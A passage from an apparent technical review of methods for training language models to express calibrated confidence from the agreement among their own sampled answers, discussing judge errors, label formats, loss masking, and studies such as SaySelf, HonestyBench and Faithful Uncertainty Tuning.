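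The risk is greater with looser rules. For short answers about people's biographies, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They used this looser rule because DeBERTa missed more true matches than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. Under it, "Shrewsbury" matches "England" and "England" matches "Kent", but "Shrewsbury" doesn't match "Kent".

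Applying the rule to the Darwin samples with the clustering algorithm gives three different results, depending on which sample comes first:

| First sample | Cluster containing "Shrewsbury" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Shrewsbury or Shropshire | Shrewsbury, Shropshire, England | 80% |
| Kent | Shrewsbury, Shropshire | 60% |
| England | All ten samples | 100% |

If "England" comes first, every later answer matches it, and the cluster contains both "Shrewsbury" and "Kent", which contradict each other. If "Kent" comes first, the two "England" samples join it instead. The samples are the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the procedure.

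Comparing every sample directly with the greedy answer avoids this, because the order of the samples no longer matters. Two-way entailment also reduces the risk, since a strict judge rarely links a specific answer to a vague one. A researcher who needs clusters can shuffle the samples, cluster them again and check whether the labels change.

### How accurate the judges are

Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge by hand on 300 samples from each question set, all generated at ordinary temperatures. It was right for 92.7% of the samples on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5 on CoQA, it was right in only 61 of 100 cases, because many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. High temperatures therefore make answers harder to compare as well as more varied.

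Newer and much larger judges don't necessarily have higher measured accuracy. Eikema and colleagues labelled 100 pairs of answers by hand as contradictory or not, and GPT-5 was right on 92 of them. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. Kuhn and colleagues used a different task and different answers, so we can't rank the judges by comparing the two results. Eikema and colleagues used GPT-5 to evaluate their finished models, but their training labels came from DeBERTa, so the 92% doesn't measure the quality of those labels.

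A simple calculation shows what such error rates do to a label. Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers truly match the reference. Let a be the share of true matches that the judge rejects and b the share of non-matches that it accepts. The average label is then

average label = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose the judge splits matching answers at rate a and merges different answers at rate b. If both rates are 8%, a true agreement rate of 100% becomes 92%, 50% stays at 50%, and 10% becomes about 16%, so the two errors together pull labels toward the middle. If the judge only splits, every label is multiplied by 1 − a. If it only merges, every label below 100% rises. Real errors are less uniform, because judges rarely fail on identical strings and fail more often on dates, places and partial names. Labels will therefore be accurate for some questions and very poor for others.

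Judge errors matter most when a rule requires every answer to match. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent only if the model's greedy answer and 15 samples were all equivalent under two-way entailment. If the judge rejected 5% of true matches, independently each time, it would accept all 15 comparisons with the greedy answer only 46% of the time (0.95 to the power of 15), and the rule would miss more than half of the self-consistent errors. The real share missed is probably smaller because many samples repeat the same wording, but a rule this strict is still more likely to undercount these errors than to overcount them.

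Clusters combine many pairwise decisions, so researchers should check them separately from those decisions. Eikema and colleagues used clusters to test whether training had changed their model's answers. A language model assigned each response to a cluster by comparing it with a randomly chosen member of each one. For ten questions, they compared the resulting clusters with clusters they had made by hand. The Rand index, which is the share of answer pairs that both clusterings treat the same way, averaged 0.96. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged only 0.48.

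The two figures differ so much because most pairs of answers in a varied set obviously differ in meaning, which makes a high Rand index easy to reach. Suppose only two of ten answers share a meaning, and the judge puts them in separate clusters. The two clusterings still agree on 44 of the 45 pairs, for a Rand index of 0.98, but the adjusted index is 0 and the label for the shared answer falls from 20% to 10%. The adjusted index is therefore more relevant to agreement labels, and it suggests that the clusters contained a fair number of errors, though Eikema and colleagues consider their results good support for the procedure.

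Judging agreement may be even harder in specialized subjects. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* (2025) reports that clustering succeeded for only 30% of questions, although the resulting measure of uncertainty was still informative.

### Word overlap as a substitute

Given these errors, it is natural to ask whether comparing meanings is worth the trouble. The cheaper alternative is to measure how many words two answers share. Ni and colleagues tested this with a score called ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed:

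ROUGE-L = 2 × (length of the shared sequence) / (total number of words in both answers)

A sentence with the wrong answer can score higher than a correct paraphrase. Compared with "Paris is the capital of France", the sentence "Berlin is the capital of France" shares five of six words in order, so it scores 10/12, or 0.83. "France's capital is Paris" shares three words but in a different order, so the longest shared sequence is one word and the score is 2/10, or 0.20.

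Ni and colleagues measure lexical agreement as the average ROUGE-L score between the greedy answer and the 20 samples. Semantic agreement is the share of samples that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct classifies as equivalent to the greedy answer. The table gives the AUROC of each measure for two small open-weight models.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B, lexical | Qwen2.5-7B, semantic | Llama-3-8B, lexical | Llama-3-8B, semantic |
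|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.650 | 0.807 | 0.653 | 0.805 |
| TriviaQA | 0.750 | 0.902 | 0.701 | 0.904 |
| HotpotQA | 0.690 | 0.801 | 0.669 | 0.836 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.678 | 0.554 | 0.579 | 0.611 |
| ParaRel | 0.664 | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| Average | 0.698 | 0.736 | 0.648 | 0.774 |

Semantic agreement did much better than lexical agreement on the first three sets for both models. But for Qwen2.5-7B, lexical agreement did better on ParaRel, whose questions come from templates, and much better on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The averages weight each set by its size, and 2WikiMultihopQA supplies a third of the questions, so it considerably narrows the gap between Qwen's two averages. On five further sets, Qwen's averages were almost equal, at 0.699 for lexical agreement and 0.702 for semantic agreement. For Llama-3-8B,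 semantic agreement did better on all ten sets.

The poor result on 2WikiMultihopQA may be due more to Qwen than to the judge. The probability that Qwen assigned to the full text of its greedy answer had an AUROC of 0.417 on these questions, which is worse than guessing. If the model often puts high probability on wrong answers, agreement rates would rank answers badly even with a perfect judge. Lexical agreement also reflects how much the wording varies, which may carry extra information about whether the model is right.

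Lexical agreement was also slightly better calibrated for Qwen2.5-7B, with an average ECE of 0.12 against 0.16 for semantic agreement. One likely reason is that differences in wording lower the score, which partly offsets the model's overconfidence. The same effect would worsen calibration for an underconfident model. A lexical score also isn't the probability of any answer, since it gives partial credit to "Berlin" when the reference is "Paris". Semantic agreement is the better default for training labels, but researchers should compare it with a lexical measure on their own questions.

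### Long answers and worked solutions

So far each answer has made a single claim. A biography makes many, and two biographies of the same person almost never mean exactly the same thing, so an agreement rate for whole biographies would be close to zero. A single number would also describe a long answer poorly, because an answer with ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, has only a 35% chance of being entirely right. Each claim therefore needs its own agreement rate.

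One way to get a confidence label for each claim is to compare it with other complete answers. Eikema and colleagues' evaluation splits a response into claims and checks each against the full text of the samples, although at least 98% of their short answers contained only one claim. In longer text, counting non-contradiction as agreement can badly overstate confidence. If one biography mentions a prize and nine others don't, none of the nine contradicts the claim, so it gets a label of 100%, even if the model made it up. Requiring the other biographies to entail the claim would give 0%, even if the model knows about the prize and left it out.

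Farquhar and colleagues judged agreement by asking questions about each claim in a long answer. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Regenerating each sentence didn't work, because a new version might discuss the person's family where the original discussed their profession. Instead, for each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the program clustered those answers with the original claim. Farquhar and colleagues averaged the entropy of the clusters over the six questions, but the same answers could also give an agreement rate, which is the share of answers that match the claim.

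This procedure requires 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims, plus the calls to write the questions and compare the answers. Most of its errors occurred because some questions missed the point of the claim. A high agreement rate on such a question shows only that the model is consistent about something other than the claim.

Mathematics and science problems also produce long outputs, but here researchers usually compare only the final answers. Two solutions that both end in 25 count as agreeing, even if their steps differ. This makes comparison easy, but the agreement rate then applies only to the final answer. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA and used OpenAI's o4-mini to check the reasoning. Solutions whose final answers had high agreement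 often contained faulty reasoning, even when the answer was correct. Faulty reasoning can easily lead to the correct answer when there are only a few options.

They therefore also had the model estimate whether each line of reasoning was correct, and trained it to prefer solutions with high estimates. With greedy decoding, the resulting model got 35.5% of the GPQA questions right, compared with 33.7% for a model trained to prefer high-agreement answers. It was also slightly ahead on grade-school mathematics and a set of easier science questions, but slightly behind on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, at 24.6% against 25.1%. Checking the reasoning also provides information that agreement among final answers can't. If a model's training labels came from final answers alone and it states 90% confidence after a worked solution, the 90% applies only to the final answer, not to the steps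 leading to it.

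## How agreement rates become training examples

To train a model on an agreement rate, a researcher writes the rate into a text for the model to imitate. In the Myanmar example, the modal answer was Yangon, which six of the ten samples gave. In the format that Steyvers and colleagues used, this becomes the following training example:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Input | Question: What is the capital of Myanmar? |
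| Desired output | The answer is Yangon and my confidence score is 0.6 |

The 0.6 here is the raw agreement rate. Steyvers and colleagues used the same form of example but replaced the agreement rate with the accuracy they had observed at that rate. They used 2,000 examples from a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, 2,000 from a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 800 trivia examples.

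The model doesn't generate any text during this training. A program feeds it the question and the desired output, and at each position reads off the probability that the model gives to the next desired token. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, adds up how surprising those tokens were:

loss = −Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens), where the sum runs over the tokens of the desired output

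Training normally masks the question's tokens, meaning it leaves them out of the loss, because the goal is not to teach the model to write questions. If the model gives "6" a probability of 10% after "0.", that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.7.

The loss also covers the word "Yangon", so this example trains the model to give that answer as well as to state its confidence in it. The loss also doesn't account for 0.6 being closer to 0.7 than to 0.1. Both properties cause problems later.

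### Which answers to include

Training on only the modal answer is the simplest choice and gives one example per question, but it makes the model give that answer more often. If "Yangon" made up 60% of the model's sampled answers before training and 80% afterwards, the 60% label is out of date. The data also contain no example of "Mandalay" with low confidence, so the model may learn which questions are hard for it without learning which of its answers are doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by only about one percentage point after training on modal answers, a change that could easily be chance.

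There is a mathematical reason to expect that training on every sampled answer, as Eikema and colleagues do, will preserve the model's mix of answers. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability after fine-tuning. When the training answers are samples from the original model, the average loss on them is

average loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y), where the sum runs over all answers y

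This is smallest when q equals p. On average, the answer part of the loss therefore does not push the model toward any answer, and the training should affect only the confidence. With ten samples per question, this holds only approximately. For OLMo2 13B, an open-weight model, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points across three question sets. The mix of answers stayed close to the original. In one version of the training, it changed less than when Eikema and colleagues asked the untrained model to express uncertainty.

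*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an answer key to choose which sampled answers become training examples. It keeps the correct answer and a limited number of wrong ones, and gives each a confidence based on how often the model produced it. In the paper's example, a model gives the correct answer 900 times and a wrong one 100 times. Each becomes one training example, so the wrong answer makes up half of the examples for that question, although it was a tenth of what the model produced. This would probably make wrong answers more common after training.

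They measured the effect on two small models, using 15 question-answering tasks. They had built one model, Instruct-T5, without training it on these tasks. The other, FLAN-T5, had already been trained on them.

| Wrong answers allowed per question | Instruct-T5, AUROC | Instruct-T5, accuracy | FLAN-T5, AUROC | FLAN-T5, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 0.529 | 0.868 | 0.609 |
| 1 | 0.737 | 0.486 | 0.876 | 0.620 |
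| 2 | 0.751 | 0.449 | 0.873 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 0.757 | 0.447 | 0.883 | 0.611 |

For Instruct-T5, including three wrong answers per question in the training data raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but lowered accuracy from 0.529 to 0.447. For most uses, the slightly better ranking doesn't justify getting eight more questions in a hundred wrong. This training was still better than none, since the original Instruct-T5 had an accuracy of 0.387 and the training data included a correct answer alongside the three wrong ones. FLAN-T5's accuracy barely changed, which Hager and colleagues tentatively attribute to its earlier training on the same tasks.

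They recommend including few wrong answers, and allowed at most one per question for their larger models, Llama 3B and Ministral 8B. After training, both models were one to three points less accurate on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations.

### Which tokens carry the loss

A researcher can include a wrong answer in a training example without training the model to produce it. To do this, the researcher masks the answer and computes the loss only on the confidence tokens, so the model reads the answer as context and learns what confidence should follow it.

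Jang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B to state their confidence after attempting a grade-school mathematics problem. A prompt asked how confident the model was, and the model had to reply with a multiple of ten from 0 to 100. Only the tokens of that reply counted toward the loss. The label was the model's accuracy across sampled answers to the problem, so right and wrong solutions to the same problem shared one label.

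Training also changed the solutions themselves. Llama's average response to the grade-school problems grew from 227 to 289 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems that were not in the training data, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%. The trained model checked its own work in about 20% of its responses to the grade-school problems, compared with under 1.5% before training, although none of the training targets contained such a check.

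This happens because a model produces its answers and its confidence with the same weights. An adjustment that makes the right confidence more probable also changes the probabilities of every other token, and a masked loss doesn't penalize those changes. Masking therefore stops the training from targeting particular answers, but the answers can still change. The content of the labels also mattered. When Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, accuracy was 2.1 points lower than with the real labels and responses were 49 tokens shorter, which put both near their original values.

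The side effects were good in this experiment, but they can also be harmful. In a variant where the model stated its confidence before solving the problem, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. Even an improvement in accuracy makes the labels less accurate, because they reflect the model's performance before training. A model that had perfectly learned its old accuracy on MATH-500 would state 41% confidence on average while getting 57% of the problems right.

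Jang and colleagues also describe an optional penalty that keeps the answers closer to the original:

total loss = confidence loss + λ × Σ KL(new ‖ original), where the sum runs over the tokens of the solution and answer

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero when they are identical. The researcher chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments λ was zero, so nothing in those runs protected the answers. Without the penalty, the variant that stated confidence first did worst.

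A stricter solution is possible with LoRA, the method Jang and colleagues used, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A developer can generate the answer with the added weights switched off and switch them on only for the confidence. The answers are exactly those of the original model, so the labels stay valid. The software is slightly more complicated because it has to change weights partway through a response.

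### Numbers, phrases and separate outputs

The examples so far express confidence as a number, which a program can easily compare with a threshold. Steyvers and colleagues used decimals from 0 to 1, while Jang and colleagues used eleven steps from 0 to 100. The surrounding text can matter more than the scale. When Jang and colleagues removed the question about confidence and had the model write the number in a second answer field, training collapsed. They suggest that the number's meaning was unclear to the model.

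Hager and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into five equal parts and append one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". Ordinary readers can understand these phrases at once, but different values within the same part get the same phrase. ECE is also awkward to compute because "high confidence" isn't a number, which is one reason Hager and colleagues report only AUROC and accuracy.

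Eikema and colleagues use nine hedges, which they matched to ranges of probability using research on how people interpret such words. They either append the hedge as a separate sentence or have another language model weave it into the answer. With the labels that their method gives in the Myanmar example, the results would look like this:

| Label | Woven in | Appended |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | It is likely that the capital of Myanmar is Yangon. | The capital of Myanmar is Yangon. It is likely. |
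| 22% | It is unlikely that the capital of Myanmar is Mandalay. | The capital of Myanmar is Mandalay. It is unlikely. |
| 0% | It is impossible that the capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw. | The capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw. It is impossible. |

The last row trains the model to call the correct answer impossible. This is partly a problem with agreement itself, but the wording makes it worse. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time has a 39% chance of matching none of nine other samples, so a label of 0% is weak evidence that the model would almost never give it. "Impossible" is also an odd way to describe one's own answer, and a phrase such as "this is a guess" would suit the bottom of the scale better.

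Rewriting each answer to include the confidence makes it read more naturally, but this requires an extra call to a language model for each example, and that model could change the answer by mistake. Appending a fixed sentence takes little compute and leaves the original answer intact.

To get confidence without generating text, Eikema and colleagues also added a small, separate output head to OLMo2 13B. The head reads the network's internal activations for a question and answer and outputs one number. They trained it to minimize the squared difference between that number and the label. Unlike the loss on text, squared error penalizes a guess of 0.1 more than a guess of 0.7 when the label is 0.6.

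Training the model to write the label as text affects what it does when it can't predict the label. Suppose a certain kind of question has a label of 95% in six cases out of ten and 5% in the other four, and the model can't tell these cases apart. After training on text, it should give "95%" a probability of 0.6 and "5%" a probability of 0.4, so under greedy decoding it always writes "95%". A head trained on squared error would output the average, 59%, which is better calibrated.

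The trained models' outputs fit this account. On 932 questions about less well-known people and works, the separate head never gave a confidence above 80% and gave 10% or less for only about 1% of answers. The model that wrote hedges into its text called 34% of its answers "impossible". Averaging pulls a head's confidence away from both ends of the scale, so the head may be less helpful to a user who needs to pick out the few answers that are almost certainly right. If the researcher freezes the rest of the network, training a head also leaves the answers unchanged, although Eikema and colleagues did not do this.

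### Too many unanimous questions

Models often give the same answer in all ten samples, so a training set built from randomly chosen questions will contain many labels of 100%. A model can then get a fairly low loss by stating 100% every time, which is close to what models already do before this training.

Steyvers and colleagues dealt with this by discarding some of the unanimous questions. They kept at most 20% more questions at the most common agreement rate than at the next most common. If 700 questions had ten matching answers and 100 had nine, they would keep about 120 of the 700.

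Thinning makes uncertain questions seem more common than they are. If 100 questions look alike to the model, and 80 have a label of 100% and 20 have a label of 50%, their average label is 90%. Removing 56 of the 80 lowers the average to 77%, and a model trained on the remaining questions will tend to be underconfident on the original mix. Steyvers and colleagues thinned their test questions in the same way, so their tests on the same question sets could not reveal such a bias. Thinning still seems worthwhile, but a developer should check calibration on questions in their natural proportions.

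They also added a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to each target, because ten samples can produce only a few different rates and they didn't want the model to memorize them. On trivia, GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence values after training with this noise and 12 without it. Neither AUROC (0.76 with noise and 0.77 without) nor ECE (0.04 and 0.05) clearly changed. The additional values therefore look more precise than they are, and a confidence of 0.63 rather than 0.61 isn't good evidence that an answer is more likely to be correct.

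Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B shows what happens when the low confidence labels are missing. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, it paired the model's most common answer with the fraction of its ten sampled answers that were correct. The labels were already concentrated at the two ends of the scale, with all ten samples correct for 963 questions, none correct for 729, and only 308 questions in between.

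Before collecting the evaluation data, Cacioli had registered a plan to train only on questions whose modal answer was correct. The aim was to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. But this filter removed 893 questions, including all 729 that the model never got right. Of the 1,107 that remained, 963 (87%) had the highest possible label. The model learned to give high confidence to everything:

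| | Before training | Correct modal answers only | All 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

The registered plan required stopping after this result. Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised AUROC to 0.774 on 1,000 new trivia questions. As a control, the same training with the labels shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501. The improvement therefore came from matching labels to questions, not from practice in writing confidence statements.

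The trained model almost always stated one of two confidence levels. Of the 1,000 answers, 498 had a confidence of 95% and 494 had 5%. The first group was right 77.1% of the time and the second 22.3%, so the model was overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom, with an ECE of about 0.18. This is expected with a text loss, greedy decoding and labels that are nearly all at the extremes. If the model assigns a 77% probability to a question belonging with the easy ones, greedy decoding will output "95%", the most probable label.

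Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. The filter was meant to protect accuracy, but accuracy fell by just as much with it, even though every training answer was then a correct modal answer. So although the unfiltered training data included wrong answers, as in the Instruct-T5 experiment, something else about the fine-tuning must have caused most of the loss.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy instead rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format that needed a different program to read, and Cacioli treats this large gain from trivia training as only suggestive.

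The study also reports that the ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new trivia questions. That signal was sampled accuracy, which uses the answer key to predict whether one more answer will match the same key, so no agreement rate should be expected to do as well. The agreement rates that Ni and colleagues measured on trivia had an AUROC of about 0.90. Much of the drop from 0.999 to 0.774 therefore comes from the answer key, which the model could not have had, although Cacioli describes the drop as the loss from compressing ten samples into one statement.

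The successful run was exploratory. Cacioli designed it after seeing the first one fail, and it used one small model and one random seed. The need for low labels probably applies to agreement labels too, since it follows from how the loss works. The 0.774 result may not carry over, because agreement labels could have been high for some questions the model never got right.

### An early recipe: SaySelf

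*SaySelf* combined most of these choices in 2024. Its training data came from 90,000 questions that require several facts each. For every question, Mistral 7B wrote 100 responses at a temperature of 1.2, nine million in all. A program grouped responses with similar meanings, took one at random from each cluster and checked whether it contained the known answer. Questions without a correct response were dropped. For the rest, a correct response became the target answer, and its label was

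confidence = round(10 × size of the correct response's cluster / 100)

Like an agreement rate, the label is a cluster size, but the cluster is chosen using the answer key. The label can also differ from sampled accuracy, because the clusters group whole responses, including the reasoning. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 60 reach the correct answer by one route, 20 reach it by another and 20 are wrong. Sampled accuracy is 80%, but the label is 6 or 2 out of 10, depending on which correct response became the target.

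Dropping the questions with no correct response removes the cases where confidence should be lowest. This filter is less drastic than Cacioli's because it keeps questions with only a few correct responses in 100. The model can learn from such data that a question is difficult, but every target answer is correct, so its training examples include no wrong answers paired with low confidence.

The target text also includes a short first-person explanation between the answer and the confidence. GPT-4 compared responses from different clusters and wrote this text to explain their disagreement, such as uncertainty about who the current president is. The loss covers all three parts.

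After this supervised stage, the model tended to state similar confidence for right and wrong answers, so *SaySelf* adds reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives a reward:

reward = 1 − 2 × (outcome − c)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.98 and a wrong one −0.62. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, so the reward favors honest reporting. A simpler reward that adds c for a correct answer and subtracts c for a wrong one does not, because its average, c × (2p − 1), is highest at full confidence whenever p is above one half and at zero confidence whenever p is below it.

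*SaySelf* reports an average calibration error over six question sets of 0.34 for the full method, 0.36 without reinforcement learning, 0.41 for the same model trained on plain agreement rates, and 0.53 for the untrained model. The paper calls this measure ECE, but it averages the distance between confidence and outcome for each answer separately, without the bins used in standard ECE. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 0.32 if it always stated 80%, which is perfect calibration, and a better 0.20 if it always stated 100%. Because a lower score can reflect more extreme confidence instead of better calibration, these results don't settle whether the full method produces better calibration than training on plain agreement rates.

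## Whether a model can learn to report its own agreement rate

Measuring an agreement rate takes ten or twenty sampled answers, but a user normally sees only one. Training on agreement labels is useful only if the model can then state, with that one answer, roughly how often other samples would agree with it.

The model's weights, the question and the temperature together determine the probability of every possible answer, so the information needed to report the agreement rate is in principle available within the system. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue from this that the task is feasible. To report a 60% chance of repeating an answer, a model has to detect that probability and put it into words, but it doesn't have to determine whether the answer is true.

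However, a model may be unable to compute its agreement rate in one pass, even though its weights determine that rate. For a short factual answer, the probabilities of the first few tokens already show much of the spread. For a mathematics problem that takes a page of working, the final answer depends on many choices the model hasn't made yet, and it may have to work through the problem many times to find out how often they lead to a given answer. Most of the evidence so far comes from short factual questions, where reporting the rate should be easiest.

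### Training on agreement alone

The largest test is HonestyBench, a dataset that Ni and colleagues built from ten public question sets. Its training part has 567,647 questions from five of these sets. They sampled 20 answers per question, or about 11.4 million answers for each model they studied.

They trained LoRA weights together with a numerical output head, using the same squared-error loss as Eikema and colleagues. The head takes as input the network's activations at the last token of the question. In the first stage of training, its target was the share of samples that agreed with the greedy answer, so this stage used no answer key.

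The head produces its number before the model has written anything, and the answers don't change. But the head gives only one number per question, so it couldn't assign 60% to Yangon and 30% to Mandalay. The model also never writes the number, so this isn't verbalized confidence. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can learn to estimate agreement, which is only part of learning to state it.

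The table compares the head with the 20 samples it learned to imitate, and with asking the untrained model for its confidence. The figures are AUROCs for separating Qwen2.5-7B's correct greedy answers from its wrong ones.

| Question set | Asking the model | Agreement among 20 samples | Head trained on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.640 | 0.807 | 0.779 |
| TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.902 | 0.862 |
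| HotpotQA | 0.665 | 0.801 | 0.773 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.544 |
| ParaRel | 0.708 | 0.629 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.736 | 0.712 |

With one pass over the question, the head came within 0.024 of sampling's average AUROC. The gap was about the same for the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, and 0.054 for Llama-3-8B. On the five question sets that supplied no training data, the head for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.697, against 0.702 for sampling. On the original five sets, it was slightly better calibrated than the agreement rate, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.16.

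AUROC for correctness is an indirect test of imitation, because two scores can separate right from wrong answers equally well yet differ on many questions. Cases where the head failed are more informative. On 2WikiMultihopQA it did little better than guessing, although asking the model directly reached 0.650. A head that had learned to recognize correct answers should have done at least that well. Its AUROC was close to that of its labels, which suggests that it learned to predict agreement, even where agreement is a poor guide to truth. A second training stage with known answers raised its AUROC above 0.8, so the network was capable of doing better.

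Ni and colleagues used the test questions from the original five sets to decide which saved version of each trained model to keep. This slightly inflates the head's results on those sets. The results on the other five sets are less affected.

### Why two samples per question were enough

Ni and colleagues also repeated the training with fewer samples behind each label:

| Samples per question | Agreement rate, AUROC | Head trained on it, AUROC |
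|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.715 |
| 10 | 0.728 | 0.714 |
| 20 | 0.736 | 0.712 |

Increasing the number of samples from two to twenty improved the agreement rate considerably but left the head's performance about the same. With two samples, the head performed better than the labels it was trained on.

This can happen because the noise in the labels averages out across questions. Suppose the true agreement rate for a question is p, the label comes from N samples, and the head outputs c. The expected loss is

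expected loss = (c − p)² + p(1 − p) / N

The second term is the variance of the label. Using fewer samples makes it larger, but it doesn't depend on c, so the loss is still smallest when c equals p. A head can't reach that minimum from one noisy label, but it can get close if the network represents many questions similarly and the head gives them similar outputs. For example, if 1,000 such questions each have a true rate of 60% and are sampled twice, each label is 0%, 50% or 100%, with a standard error of about 35 percentage points. The average of all 1,000 labels has a standard error of about 1 point.

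For a fixed number of sampled answers, labeling more questions is therefore usually better than labeling each one more precisely. Drawing two samples per question instead of twenty would have reduced the total from 11.4 million to 1.1 million. This probably depends on having many questions. Steyvers and colleagues trained on a few thousand examples, and noisy labels could do more harm at that scale.

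Averaging removes errors only if they are as likely to be too high as too low. Ni and colleagues compared the samples with a separately generated greedy answer, so their labels were right on average. If they had used the modal share instead, averaging would not have removed its upward bias in small samples. Averaging also doesn't help if the judge regularly merges different answers, or if the model repeats the same mistake in every sample.

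More precise labels evidently wouldn't have closed the remaining gap between the head and sampling. Adding training questions helped, though by less and less as the training set grew. Some of the gap may reflect information that appears only once the model starts to answer.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method from Eikema and colleagues, trains a model to put its agreement rates into words. It fine-tunes the model on its own sampled answers, each with a hedge that reflects how many of the other nine answers to the same question don't contradict it. The 5,654 training questions came from PopQA, which covers mostly obscure people and works. On a single Nvidia H100 processor, creating the data took 15 hours and fine-tuning took about two and a half.

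To evaluate the result, they needed to compare words with agreement rates. They used a score from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. For an answer that makes n claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − agreement rate|, where the sum runs over the n claims

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to the claim based only on the answer's wording. A language model estimates this number. In the Myanmar example, "Mandalay" had an agreement rate of 22%. If the answer says flatly that the capital is Mandalay, decisiveness is 1 and faithfulness is 0.22. If the answer says that this is unlikely, and a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 25%, faithfulness is 0.97. The second answer is faithful even though it gives the wrong city.

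A simple average over many answers would give a high score to a model that always sounds certain, as long as its samples usually agree. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by agreement rate, average the faithfulness within each bin, and average the bins with equal weight to get conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because its faithfulness in each bin equals the agreement rate there. In 2024, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. When the prompt asked for hedges, the best score was 0.70.

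The table shows the cMFG of OLMo2 13B before and after training. All the trained versions learned from PopQA alone.

| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Untrained, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained, hedge appended | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Separate numerical head | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

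These are large gains, but 0.5 is too low a baseline for judging them. A model that made every answer sound 50% likely would score about 0.75, because agreement rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. On its own, a score of 0.78 could mean that the model had learned little more than to sound unsure.

The model's hedges show that it learned more than this. Assigning the woven-in hedges from the PopQA test to the answers at random, with each hedge read as the midpoint of its probability range, would give an expected cMFG of about 0.63. The actual cMFG is well above that, at 0.78, so the model must have matched its hedges to its answers. For the numerical head, random assignment would give 0.70, and the actual cMFG is 0.81. The head's advantage in the table therefore comes partly from its preference for numbers near the middle of the scale.

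Training made the woven-in version less faithful on 94 of the 932 test answers, mostly where the agreement rate was high. The untrained model always sounds certain, which suits those answers, so an unnecessary hedge lowers the score. Results also varied between models. Tülu3 8B reached 0.71 with woven-in hedges but only 0.59 with appended ones, which was no better than prompting it.

The method should leave the model's answers alone and change only how it expresses them. OLMo2 13B lost at most 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, as noted earlier. A more direct test compared the mix of answers before and after training. For each question, Eikema and colleagues drew 20 answers from each version of the model, clustered all 40 by meaning and computed the total variation distance:

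distance = ½ × Σ |share before − share after|, where the sum runs over the answer clusters

If training changed a model's answers from 60% Yangon, 30% Mandalay and 10% Naypyidaw to 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance between the two sets of answers would be 0.1. Two batches of 20 answers from the same model also differ by chance, so the researchers measured the distance between such batches as a baseline. The distances between answers from before and after training were close to this baseline. This is good evidence against a large change in the answers, although errors in the clustering could hide a small one.

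### Tests on other models and tasks

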